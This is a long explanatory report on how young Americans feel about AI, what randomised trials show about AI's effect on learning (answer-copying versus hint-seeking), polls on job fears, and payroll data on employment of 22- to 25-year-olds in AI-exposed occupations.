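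Differently worded questions produce higher figures. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) reports that in the March survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, three-quarters said their school had discussed what they could and could not use AI for, and just over half had learned how to use it safely. Both surveys found that schools talk about rules more than about safety.

Many pupils get advice at home instead. Gallup found that 59% had talked to their parents about AI, and 79% of those conversations covered the risk of relying on it too much. So nearly half of all pupils have discussed that risk with a parent, which may have added to their worries about learning.

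Gallup's evidence that guidance benefits pupils is more about their use of AI and their confidence than their feelings. *Preparing the Heartland for an AI Future* (Gallup, 2025) reports on a survey of nearly 1,500 people aged 13 to 28 in 20 states of the Midwest and South. Where schools clearly permitted AI, 66% of pupils used it at least weekly, compared with 44% where schools banned it or had no official policy. The report says teachers can help manage pupils' anxiety by discussing AI's effects on their lives, but it doesn't report whether pupils whose teachers do this are less anxious than others.

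Even a direct comparison would not establish the cause, because pupils who already like AI may remember a teacher's advice better. Prothero notes that in RAND's data, heavier use of AI for schoolwork was associated with both school permission and a lack of worry about critical thinking, but this does not show whether any of the three affects the others.

Pupils were also much less anxious about AI than Gen Z adults in 2025, before most pupils had received much help with it. In the 20-state survey, 14% said any class had taught them to use AI, and 10% agreed that their teachers had prepared them to use it in future jobs or education. Something other than guidance must therefore explain most of the difference between pupils and adults. One possibility comes from Hrynowski, who told The 74 (*Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the change in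 mood may come from high school seniors and college students who fear that AI is taking the jobs they trained for. Showing these students how to study with a chatbot would do little to ease that fear.

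## What experiments show about AI and learning

Experiments partly support the worry that AI will make learning harder. People who let AI supply the answers tend to do worse when they later work without it, but those who use it for hints and explanations tend to do about as well as people without AI, and sometimes better.

The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who may use AI. They must then test everyone without AI to measure learning. Tools such as ChatGPT can improve a student's work while disrupting the memory and independent problem-solving that lasting learning requires, according to *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026).

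Researchers often give results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

### Trials in which AI lowered later scores

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants practised a task either alone or with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

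| Task | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm because the researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Weak participants could pass that check with the chatbot's help but not without it. In the second trial, the researchers checked everyone's skill before the practice, and the gap fell from 17 points to six (0.20 SD).

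Skipped problems account for about half of the gap in each trial, and wrong answers for the rest. Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence, though in the second trial the difference could be due to chance. Pay in the fractions trials did not depend on correct answers, so people might give up less easily in an exam that counts.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) found a similar effect among school pupils. In the autumn 2023 trial, nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised without AI, some with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others with a tutor version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers.

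KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the later test. Pupils with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems but did only as well on the test as those without AI. Pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

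Experienced adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They did not finish significantly faster than the others, and they scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 standard deviations) on a 27-point quiz taken without AI. With so few participants, the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

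The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, which probably taught them more. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, sells AI coding tools but published the unfavourable result on its site.

### Trials in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from access to AI among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All of them could use the web, and about half could also use AI, which in practice nearly always meant ChatGPT running GPT-4o. In tests without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher the same day (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a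 week later (0.21 SD).

It is just possible that the later gain was due to chance. On the same-day test, students in the AI group broke the rules more often, and leaving out those who admitted it lowers the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later. The gain on essays is less certain than the gain on tests. Contractor and Reyes reported little change in essay quality in a July 2026 version of their paper and an improvement in the October version.

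Students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, far more than the measured effect of 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its effect at 3.0 points.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with more than 6,000 middle school pupils in Tennessee. All of them used the same maths practice platform for one class period, but some also had an AI tutor designed to withhold answers. The benefit was clearest among pupils who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. A week later, those in this group who had the tutor scored about three points higher than those without it on the first type of exercise they had practised, though the difference could be due to chance.

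The three-in-a-row rule gave pupils a reason to understand the help, because copying one answer would leave them stuck on the next question. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Turkish tutor may have produced no gain because pupils lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers.

Gains have been larger where teachers used AI over several weeks. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the 48 classrooms were to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their maths lessons. Google reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. It was testing its own product but had registered its plans in advance. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test, so about 7% were missing.

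The result also depends on what the comparison group did. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* cites a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI tutoring in Nigeria, where pupils attended twelve 90-minute sessions after school with teachers present. The comparison group had no sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the 18 extra hours of English lessons rather than the AI.

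*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by physicist Gregory Kestin and colleagues, describes a Harvard trial that compared an AI tutor with a class in which students solved problems together and got feedback from an instructor. The 194 undergraduates learned more in less time with the tutor, which had instructions to make them try a problem before it revealed the answer, as KQED reports. The students were motivated and attended a selective university, and the trial covered only two weeks of one course.

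### What the average hides

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other trials that tested learners without AI and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a likely range of 0.08 to 0.29. That is respectable compared with the median effect they cite of 0.10 SD across 747 education trials of all kinds. The evidence is weaker for programming, where *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies and found a gain of 0.14 SD, which could easily be due to chance.

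An earlier meta-analysis of ChatGPT's effect on students' performance and higher-order thinking has been retracted, so not every published average is reliable. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of AI in maths teaching, includes the retraction notice in its reference list.

Many of the 14 trials tested specially built AI tutors, so the positive average also doesn't show that ordinary chatbots help the typical student. A good AI tutor can raise the average even if students who copy answers from an ordinary chatbot learn less.

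### Answers, hints and cognitive offloading

The programmers and the Middlebury undergraduates used the same model under the same time limit but had opposite results. One likely reason is that the researchers gave them different instructions and incentives. Contractor and Reyes told students their main task was to learn and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could.

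People within each trial also used AI differently. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for people who never had AI.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar divide when they watched recordings of the programmers at work. Groups that relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged 24% to 39% on the quiz. Groups that asked for explanations, or wrote the code themselves after asking about concepts, averaged 65% to 86%. Each group had only two to seven people.

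At Middlebury, students who had used AI to explain things were 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group after a week. Students who had let AI do the work were 0.24 standard deviations behind, but that group had only about six people.

These comparisons may exaggerate the importance of how people use AI, because participants chose how to use it. In Liu and colleagues' trial, some people who had the chatbot said they had not used it. They practised without help, as the comparison group did, but later solved 89% of the problems, 12 points more than that group. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups' scores on three easy problems at the start had not differed significantly.

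Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that provide better evidence. In each, researchers randomly selected some users of an AI tool and steered them away from copying. Test scores improved in four of the experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations (SD). One of the four is the Turkish trial, where the difference between the tutor and the plain chatbot was 0.18 SD. In one of the other two experiments, a tutor that guided students step by step did no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

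The likely mechanism is cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work. People do this whenever they use a calculator or write a shopping list, usually without harm, because they only need the result. A pupil adding fractions for homework needs the practice more than the result. She has to remember the method, apply it and notice her mistakes, and each attempt makes the next one easier. She skips all of these steps if she is given the answer, but still has to do most of them if she is given a hint.

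Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers may also make unaided work feel slow, which could explain why people gave up sooner. Their trials can't separate this effect from lack of practice. Ten minutes with a chatbot probably didn't make anyone forget fractions, so most of the gap is better explained by people failing to gain skill than by their losing it.

The use that did harm in these trials is close to the speed-focused AI that most of Gen Z expected to make learning harder. The trials give much less support to the broader belief that any use of AI for schoolwork weakens thinking.

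### When students choose how long to study

Middlebury students spent about 33 minutes on the task whether or not they had AI. At home, a student who finishes early can stop, and this could cancel the benefit. The study session alone raised scores by 1.02 SD, and AI added 0.28, for a total of 1.30. If learning is proportional to study time, students with AI would learn no more than the others once they cut that time by a share *x*, where:

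1.30 × (1 − *x*) = 1.02, so *x* ≈ 22%

Two large studies suggest that students cut their time by more than this. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are not. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by 31.3% among high school students, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle school students, but did not measurably change among fifth graders.

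Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students also gained less knowledge. The age pattern is consistent with surveys showing that middle school students use AI less than older students. But students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and FutureEd cautions that the study does not establish how much students use AI or how much it harms them.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, found a much larger effect in a Chinese county. They had up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 and asked each pupil when they had started using AI. They compared changes in users' scores with changes over the same months among pupils who never used it. After about six months, users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%.

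The losses were concentrated among the 81% of users who finished their homework unusually fast. Users who took as long as non-users had only small losses, which again suggests that the harm comes from skipping the work.

This design is weaker than a randomised trial because pupils chose whether and when to start using AI. The World Bank article points out that a pupil whose parents move away for work might both turn to AI and fall behind because of the move. Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls of this size almost never happened among non-users, and that the two groups' scores had moved together until the users started.

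Even so, the size of the effect, 1.4 SD, calls for caution. A fall that large would take an average pupil to about the 8th percentile. The figure is so large partly because averages across seven to nine subjects vary less from pupil to pupil than marks in one subject do. Measured against the spread of marks in a single subject, the fall is about half as large, but still more than twice the gain from the tutoring programme in Nigeria.

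### Weaker evidence on critical thinking

Three well-known studies from 2025 cover thinking more broadly, but they provide less evidence about learning than the trials do. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. According to Strömberg and colleagues, those who used ChatGPT had weaker connections between brain regions while writing and more trouble recalling their own arguments.

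Liu and colleagues list the MIT study among work limited by small samples, in which a few unusual participants can change the result. The memory finding fits cognitive offloading, since people tend to remember less of a text they did not write. The brain recordings are harder to interpret. They indicate that people did less mental work while using ChatGPT, which is different from a lasting loss of ability.

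Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. The workers reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. These self-reports may be wrong, and putting less effort into a routine email doesn't necessarily make someone a worse thinker.

Gerlich, in *AI Tools in Society*, found that people who used AI more often had lower critical-thinking scores. Straight Arrow News' *Is AI helping students learn* describes a 2025 study of 666 people that had this result. The cause is uncertain, as it is for Gallup's link between use and feelings. Frequent use may weaken critical thinking, or people who find it difficult may turn to AI more often.

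Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of other researchers' studies, concludes that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance. Microsoft sells AI tools to schools, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

The randomised trials do little to fill this gap because they tested people on fractions, reading passages, a code library or a single science topic, and doing well on one of these does not show that someone can judge an argument well. The reading trial comes closest to testing that skill, but it lasted about 13 minutes.

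### How far results from older models carry over

Most of these trials used models that AI companies have since replaced. The Turkish pupils had GPT-4, and the programmers and Middlebury students had GPT-4o. But the models' mistakes do not seem to be the main cause of the harm. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the GPT-5 chatbot had the correct solution to each fraction problem in advance, and people who relied on it still did worse afterwards.

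Better models could make the problem worse, because they can complete more of an assignment without help. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, because the user no longer has to work out what to ask. In their trial, some programmers spent several minutes writing a single question, and that thinking may have helped them learn.

Results may also improve, since companies now offer features designed for teaching, such as Guided Learning, and students and teachers may adapt. In the Chinese study, the estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, while the tools were improving.

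The exact effect sizes measured with older models are a poor guide to how much today's students gain or lose. The difference between using AI to get answers and using it to get help is more likely to hold for newer models, since it appeared with GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Effects over years

The longest of these trials lasted eight weeks, but many pupils will use AI throughout their education. Small losses could add up because later lessons build on earlier ones. The losses could also fade if pupils learn to use AI well or if schools move more work into the classroom.

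The Chinese study comes closest to offering long-term evidence. In June 2025, pupils who used AI scored about 7% lower on average than expected in the entrance exams for high school and college. Among those who had started at least two years earlier, the estimated loss was 24% in the high school exam and 18% in the college exam. Few pupils had started that early, so these figures depend on a small and possibly unusual group. Pupils also take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers could not check, as they had with the monthly exams, whether users' and non-users' scores followed the same trend before the users took up AI.

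*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but not at the scale at which people now use AI. AI companies have records at that scale, but these do not show what users can do without AI.

Non-users are also becoming too rare to provide a good comparison. About 80% of the Chinese pupils used AI by June 2025, and 81% of Gen Z used it at least occasionally in Gallup's 2026 survey. A long trial would probably have to compare different ways of using AI. For example, researchers could give some schools a tutor that withholds answers, leave others with ordinary chatbots, and test all the pupils without AI several years later.

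## What young workers and students expect AI to do to jobs

Young people with jobs became more wary of AI at work between 2025 and 2026. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 48% of employed Gen Zers thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the potential benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. The share who saw more benefit than risk fell from 20% to 15%, and the remaining 37% rated the two about equal.

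Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 11-point rise, but it could explain the five-point fall in the share who saw more benefit.

Gallup also asked workers which kind of work they would trust more. Most (69%) chose work that someone had completed without AI, while 28% chose work completed with AI's help and 3% chose work done by AI alone. A year earlier, 64% had chosen work done without AI, so the change is within the margin of error. Because Gallup asked for a preference, the 69% may include workers who also trust AI-assisted work, but less.

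### What workers may have meant by "risks"

Gallup did not ask workers whether they feared losing a job or failing to find one. A worker who sees more risk than benefit could be thinking of layoffs, errors, leaks of private data or skills lost through lack of practice.

Gallup interpreted the result differently in the two reports. In 2025, it suggested that for many workers the risks might relate to the quality of what AI produces. In 2026, it discussed the result alongside uncertainty about entry-level jobs. It asked no follow-up question that could support either interpretation.

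The trust question comes closest to measuring doubts about quality, and its answers changed less than half as much as the answers about risk. Doubts about quality may therefore not have been the main reason for the rise, although both changes are too imprecise to be sure. The change of wording from "workplace" to "workforce" may also have contributed.

Some workers may worry about getting into trouble for using AI. In 2025, only 39% were certain that their employer allowed it, 10% said their employer banned it and 21% did not know. Fifty-five percent said their employer had no formal rules on AI.

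The question also left out everyone without a job, including students about to graduate and job seekers, who have the most reason to worry about getting hired.

### Fewer jobs in the country

Other polls included direct questions about jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Gallup and Bentley University asked about the next ten years and found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share who expected an increase fell from 14% to 5%.

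Both rises exceed the margins of error estimated earlier for these age groups, though the Bentley-Gallup rise does so only narrowly. The nine-point fall in the share expecting more jobs is stronger evidence of a real change than its size suggests, because margins of error are smaller at such low percentages. With 300 young respondents a year, the margin on that change would be about seven points.

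The gap between young adults and older people narrowed on this question too. In 2024, young adults were five points less likely than people aged 30 to 49 to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, and eight points less likely than people aged 50 to 64. By 2026, between 72% and 74% of each group expected this. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expected fewer jobs, a larger share than among young adults.

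But the same forecast matters more to younger people. Someone aged 25 now will be 45 at the end of Pew's 20-year period and will probably have decades of work left, while most people now aged 60 will have retired.

### Their own jobs and prospects

Far fewer people expect to lose the job they have. Fortune (2026) reports a poll in which 18% of American workers of all ages thought new technology, including AI, was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their current job within five years. The figure was 15% in 2025. Among people whose employers had adopted AI, it was 23%.

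The shorter period partly explains the contrast with the forecasts for the country. Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If ten people leave a company of 100 in a year and it hires only five replacements, it ends the year with 95 staff, and everyone who wanted to stay is still there. The five missing jobs would have gone to applicants, many of them young, so a young person can worry about AI and jobs without expecting to be fired.

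In Harvard IOP's autumn 2025 Youth Poll, 59% of 18- to 29-year-olds saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing to other countries and 31% for immigration. GovTech's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?* splits the 59% into 26% who called the threat major and 33% who called it minor. Another 23% saw no threat.

The poll also found that 41% expected AI to make work less meaningful, compared with 14% who expected it to make work more meaningful. College graduates were somewhat more likely than people with no degree to think AI would take opportunities away from them (49% versus 42%), and women were more likely to think so than men (48% versus 40%).

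Many teenagers share the concern. Junior Achievement (2026), a nonprofit that teaches young people about money and work, commissioned a survey of 1,005 Americans aged 13 to 17 in June. It found that 55% were concerned about AI's effect on their ability to get a job, including 21% who were strongly concerned. But 68% said they felt optimistic or hopeful about the future, and 61% thought their school was preparing them well for a world changed by AI.

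| Poll | Who answered | What they expected or feared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup, 2026 | Ages 18–29 | Fewer US jobs within ten years | 75% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Ages 18–29 | Fewer US jobs within 20 years | 73% |
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | Ages 18–29 | A major or minor threat to their own job prospects | 59% |
| Junior Achievement, June 2026 | Ages 13–17 | Harm to their own ability to get a job | 55% |
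| Harvard, autumn 2025 | Ages 18–29 | Fewer opportunities for themselves | 44% |
| Poll reported by Fortune, 2026 | Workers of all ages | Loss of their current job within five years | 18% |

The polls differ in wording and timing, so small gaps between rows mean little. The large gap is between the last row, which covers all ages, and the rest. None of these polls gives a separate figure for young workers who expect to lose their current job.

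### Blaming AI for a hard job market

Talev reports that in the Axios survey of 18- to 34-year-olds, 3% said they had already lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI, and another 24% said they knew someone who had.

The 24% sounds like evidence of widespread losses, but a small number of losses could produce it, because most people know how many others are faring at work. Suppose that 1% of workers had lost a job to AI and that each respondent knew about 30 workers. If the losses were spread at random, the share of respondents who knew at least one person affected would be:

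1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

People may also be wrong about why a friend lost a job. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the polling firm behind the survey, told Talev that AI is a big disruptor but that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause".

Young Americans have become more pessimistic about finding work. Gallup's *Young Americans' Job Market Pessimism Stands Out Globally* (2026) reports that 43% of Americans aged 15 to 34 thought 2025 was a good time to find a job where they lived, down 27 points from 2023. The drop was steepest among young women, the most educated and those without full-time jobs. Gallup suggests that anxiety about AI may be part of the reason but notes that its data do not measure this.

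The international results suggest that AI is not the whole reason. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, young people's confidence held up much better, and 51% thought it was a good time to find a job. Young people there have access to chatbots too. American employers may have adopted AI faster, but conditions specific to the United States probably also matter.

Polls also find pessimism about jobs when the question doesn't mention AI. In spring 2026, Harvard IOP asked 342 students at four-year colleges how easy it would be for their classmates to find a permanent job, given the state of the economy, and 70% expected it to be difficult. When the same poll asked all its respondents which national issue concerned them most, only 1% named jobs or unemployment, while 10% named the economy in general and 7% named inflation. People who tell pollsters that AI threatens their prospects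 may have other worries about money and work too.

### Students who reconsider their majors

The 74 reports that 42% of bachelor's degree students have "reconsidered their major because of AI". News reports on the 2026 survey often mention this finding, but it comes from the Lumina-Gallup study of college students, the source of the coursework figures above.

According to Zhang and Johnson, in *AI has students rethinking their majors*, the question asked how much, if at all, students had thought about a change of major or field "because of the impact AI might have". Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* gives the results:

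| Because of AI, students ... | Bachelor's degree | Associate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Thought "a great deal" about changing their field | 13% | 15% |
| Thought at least "a fair amount" about it | 42% | 56% |
| Changed their field | 13% | 19% |

(An associate degree usually takes two years.) Most of the 42% had therefore given a change "a fair amount" of thought. At most about three in ten of them had switched.

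The results are imprecise. Gallup recruited the students from an opt-in panel, unlike the respondents to its Gen Z survey. These students were aged 18 to 59, so some were too old to be Gen Z. Across both kinds of degree, slightly more students said they had changed their field because of AI (16%) than said they had thought a great deal about doing so (14%). Some may have switched without much thought, or taken the question about considering a change to mean a further change.

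Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* reports that 60% of male students had considered a change, compared with 38% of female students, and that 21% of men and 12% of women had made one. Yet women are more anxious about AI in Gallup's results and more pessimistic in Harvard's, so considering a new major is not a simple measure of fear. One possible reason for the gap is the subjects men and women study, since technology students were among the most likely to consider switching.

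A student may also change subject to work with AI. About one in seven of the students cited preparing for AI and other new technology as an important reason for enrolling in college, and 12% cited concern about AI's effect on the job market. The study shows that many students consider AI when making plans, but not whether they are trying to avoid it or work with it.

### Expecting to need AI and resenting it

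The share of K-12 students who expect to need AI skills at work barely changed, while Gen Z's feelings about AI worsened. In 2026, 48% of K-12 students told Gallup they would need to know how to use AI in their future careers, compared with 45% the year before, a difference well within the margin of error. About a third of all K-12 students had discussed AI's importance for future careers with their parents (57% of the 59% who had talked to their parents about AI).

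In 2025, Gallup found that 53% of pupils whose schools permitted AI expected to need it in their jobs, compared with 36% of those whose schools banned it. Schools that allow AI may persuade pupils that it matters, or they may serve families who already think so.

Young people can expect to need AI at work without liking it, because they are predicting what employers will require. Gallup has not published how many pupils both expect to need AI and feel angry about it, and the totals are low enough that the two groups might not overlap at all. But most members of Gen Z who feel angry about AI do use it.

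Competition can give people a good reason to use AI even if they reasonably wish it did not exist. If one job applicant uses AI to send 100 applications instead of 20, her chances improve. Once every applicant does the same, employers receive five times as many applications for the same number of jobs. Nobody's chances are better than before, but anyone who stopped would fall behind.

*Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?* (2026) surveyed university students about a proposed AI study companion. Only 27% thought its users would have an advantage over non-users, but 58% said they would feel compelled to adopt one if other students were gaining an advantage. The companion was hypothetical, so their real behaviour might differ.

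Some people who expect to need AI don't feel pressured to use it. *Generative AI Usage of University Students* (2026) describes interviews in which students expected AI skills to become a normal job requirement. One participant saw using AI at university as good preparation because "everyone will be working with ChatGPT or GenAI in the future".

Regular use of AI at work can also make its threat to jobs feel more real. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analysed four rounds of Gallup's surveys of American workers of all ages from 2023 to early 2026. In most rounds, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Only 3% to 4% of all workers usually gave that answer.

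Makridis suggests that a worker who watches AI speed up a task may start to wonder whether the task still needs a person. The type of job could also explain the pattern. Workers in occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks were more fearful, and they have more opportunities to use AI.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Gallup's finding that Gen Z's daily AI users are less anxious than non-users, because Gen Z rated their feelings about AI in general, while these workers judged the future of their own jobs. A 24-year-old paralegal could enjoy using a chatbot and feel no general anxiety about AI, but still doubt that her firm will need as many paralegals in five years.

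The link between frequent AI use and fear was also weaker among workers who felt well treated, by 6.8 points among those who felt most respected at work and by 11.1 points among those who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Gallup sells management advice, so it has an interest in this result, but the pattern held when Makridis followed the same workers over time.

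## What employment data show about AI and young workers

Most young adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, but employment data show no such fall so far. However, employment has weakened for people in their early 20s in occupations where AI could do much of the work, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this weakening is due to AI.

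### Unemployment among recent graduates

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks recent graduates, whom it defines as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report on the bank's figures, puts their unemployment rate at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year. The rate had risen from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, when Gallup finished its Gen Z survey. The national rate was 4.2% in September 2026, according to SparkyData's *Most of New York City's recent unemployment gap* (2026).

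Unemployment rates leave out graduates who have settled for a job that doesn't usually require a degree. The bank calls them underemployed, and their share rose slightly to 42.5% while unemployment fell. Some of their jobs pay well or lead to better ones.

Neither figure shows the cause. Many recent graduates blame AI for their trouble finding work, but economists are less sure, according to the NPR report *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026). To look for AI's influence, researchers compare jobs that AI could affect greatly with jobs it could hardly affect.

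### The payroll study and its measure of exposure

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known comparison of this kind. The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million workers at American employers. They followed the same companies every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. ADP helps fund their lab and may review the paper to keep confidential information out.

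For their main measure of exposure, they used ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Eloundou and colleagues. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-4 model rated the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It counts as half if that would also require extra software built on the model. If an occupation had ten equally important tasks, of which four counted in full, four counted as half and two did not count, its score would be:

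(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.6

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software developers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists have high exposure, while cleaners and construction workers have low exposure.

These ratings describe what AI could do, not what employers use it for. As a check, the economists also ranked occupations by how often people ask Anthropic's Claude models for help with each occupation's tasks, and tried five other published measures. All of these measures showed a similar pattern for young workers.

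### What the 19% gap means

Total employment at these companies grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment grew by about 4% even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed occupations. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If each side had started with 100 young workers, the numbers would be:

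| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would also have had 110 young workers. They had 21 fewer, which is 19% of 110:

(110 − 89) ÷ 110 ≈ 19%

About half of the 19% is a fall in employment, and the rest is growth that exposed occupations did not have. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

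The figure can also make the harm to young people as a whole look larger than it is, because a person who takes a less exposed job instead of a more exposed one affects both sides of the comparison. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample had jobs in the two most exposed groups and 43 had other jobs. Suppose that three of the 57 had ended up in less exposed jobs instead, and that nothing else had changed. The gap would be:

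1 − (54 ÷ 57) ÷ (46 ÷ 43) ≈ 11%

Everyone in this example still has a job, though some may not have the one they wanted. In the real sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for only most of the loss, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew.

Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI. The gap among the youngest workers has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

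### Fewer hires, not more departures

The young workers' losses came from reduced hiring. Employers have hired at a lower rate overall since 2022, but hiring of young people slowed most in exposed occupations. Young workers in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. This fits the polls, in which young people worried more about their prospects than workers in general worried about losing their current jobs.

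Anthropic's data distinguish requests in which Claude takes over a task (automation) from those in which it helps a person do it (augmentation). Young people's employment fell in occupations where automation was common, but not in those where augmentation was. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed both types of use together with total use, occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had employment growth about ten points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds.

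The economists suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge people learn from books and manuals than knowledge they gain from experience. A new bookkeeper has mostly textbook knowledge, while one with 20 years in the job also knows which clients make mistakes and how to bring them up.

Base pay changed little with exposure to AI, even for new recruits. However, the records leave out bonuses and company shares, an important part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

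### Rival causes

Occupations more exposed to AI also employ more graduates, pay better and are easier to do from home, so any shock that hit office work after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternative explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in the relevant way, using data from companies with records going back to 2018.

| Compared occupations with similar ... | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Margin of error |
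|---|---|---|
| (No adjustment) | −18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | ±8 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15 points | ±9 |
| Shares of college graduates | −9 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8 points | ±11 |

This gap is between the most and least exposed of the five groups, so it differs slightly from the 19% comparison. The margins are calculated from the published standard errors.

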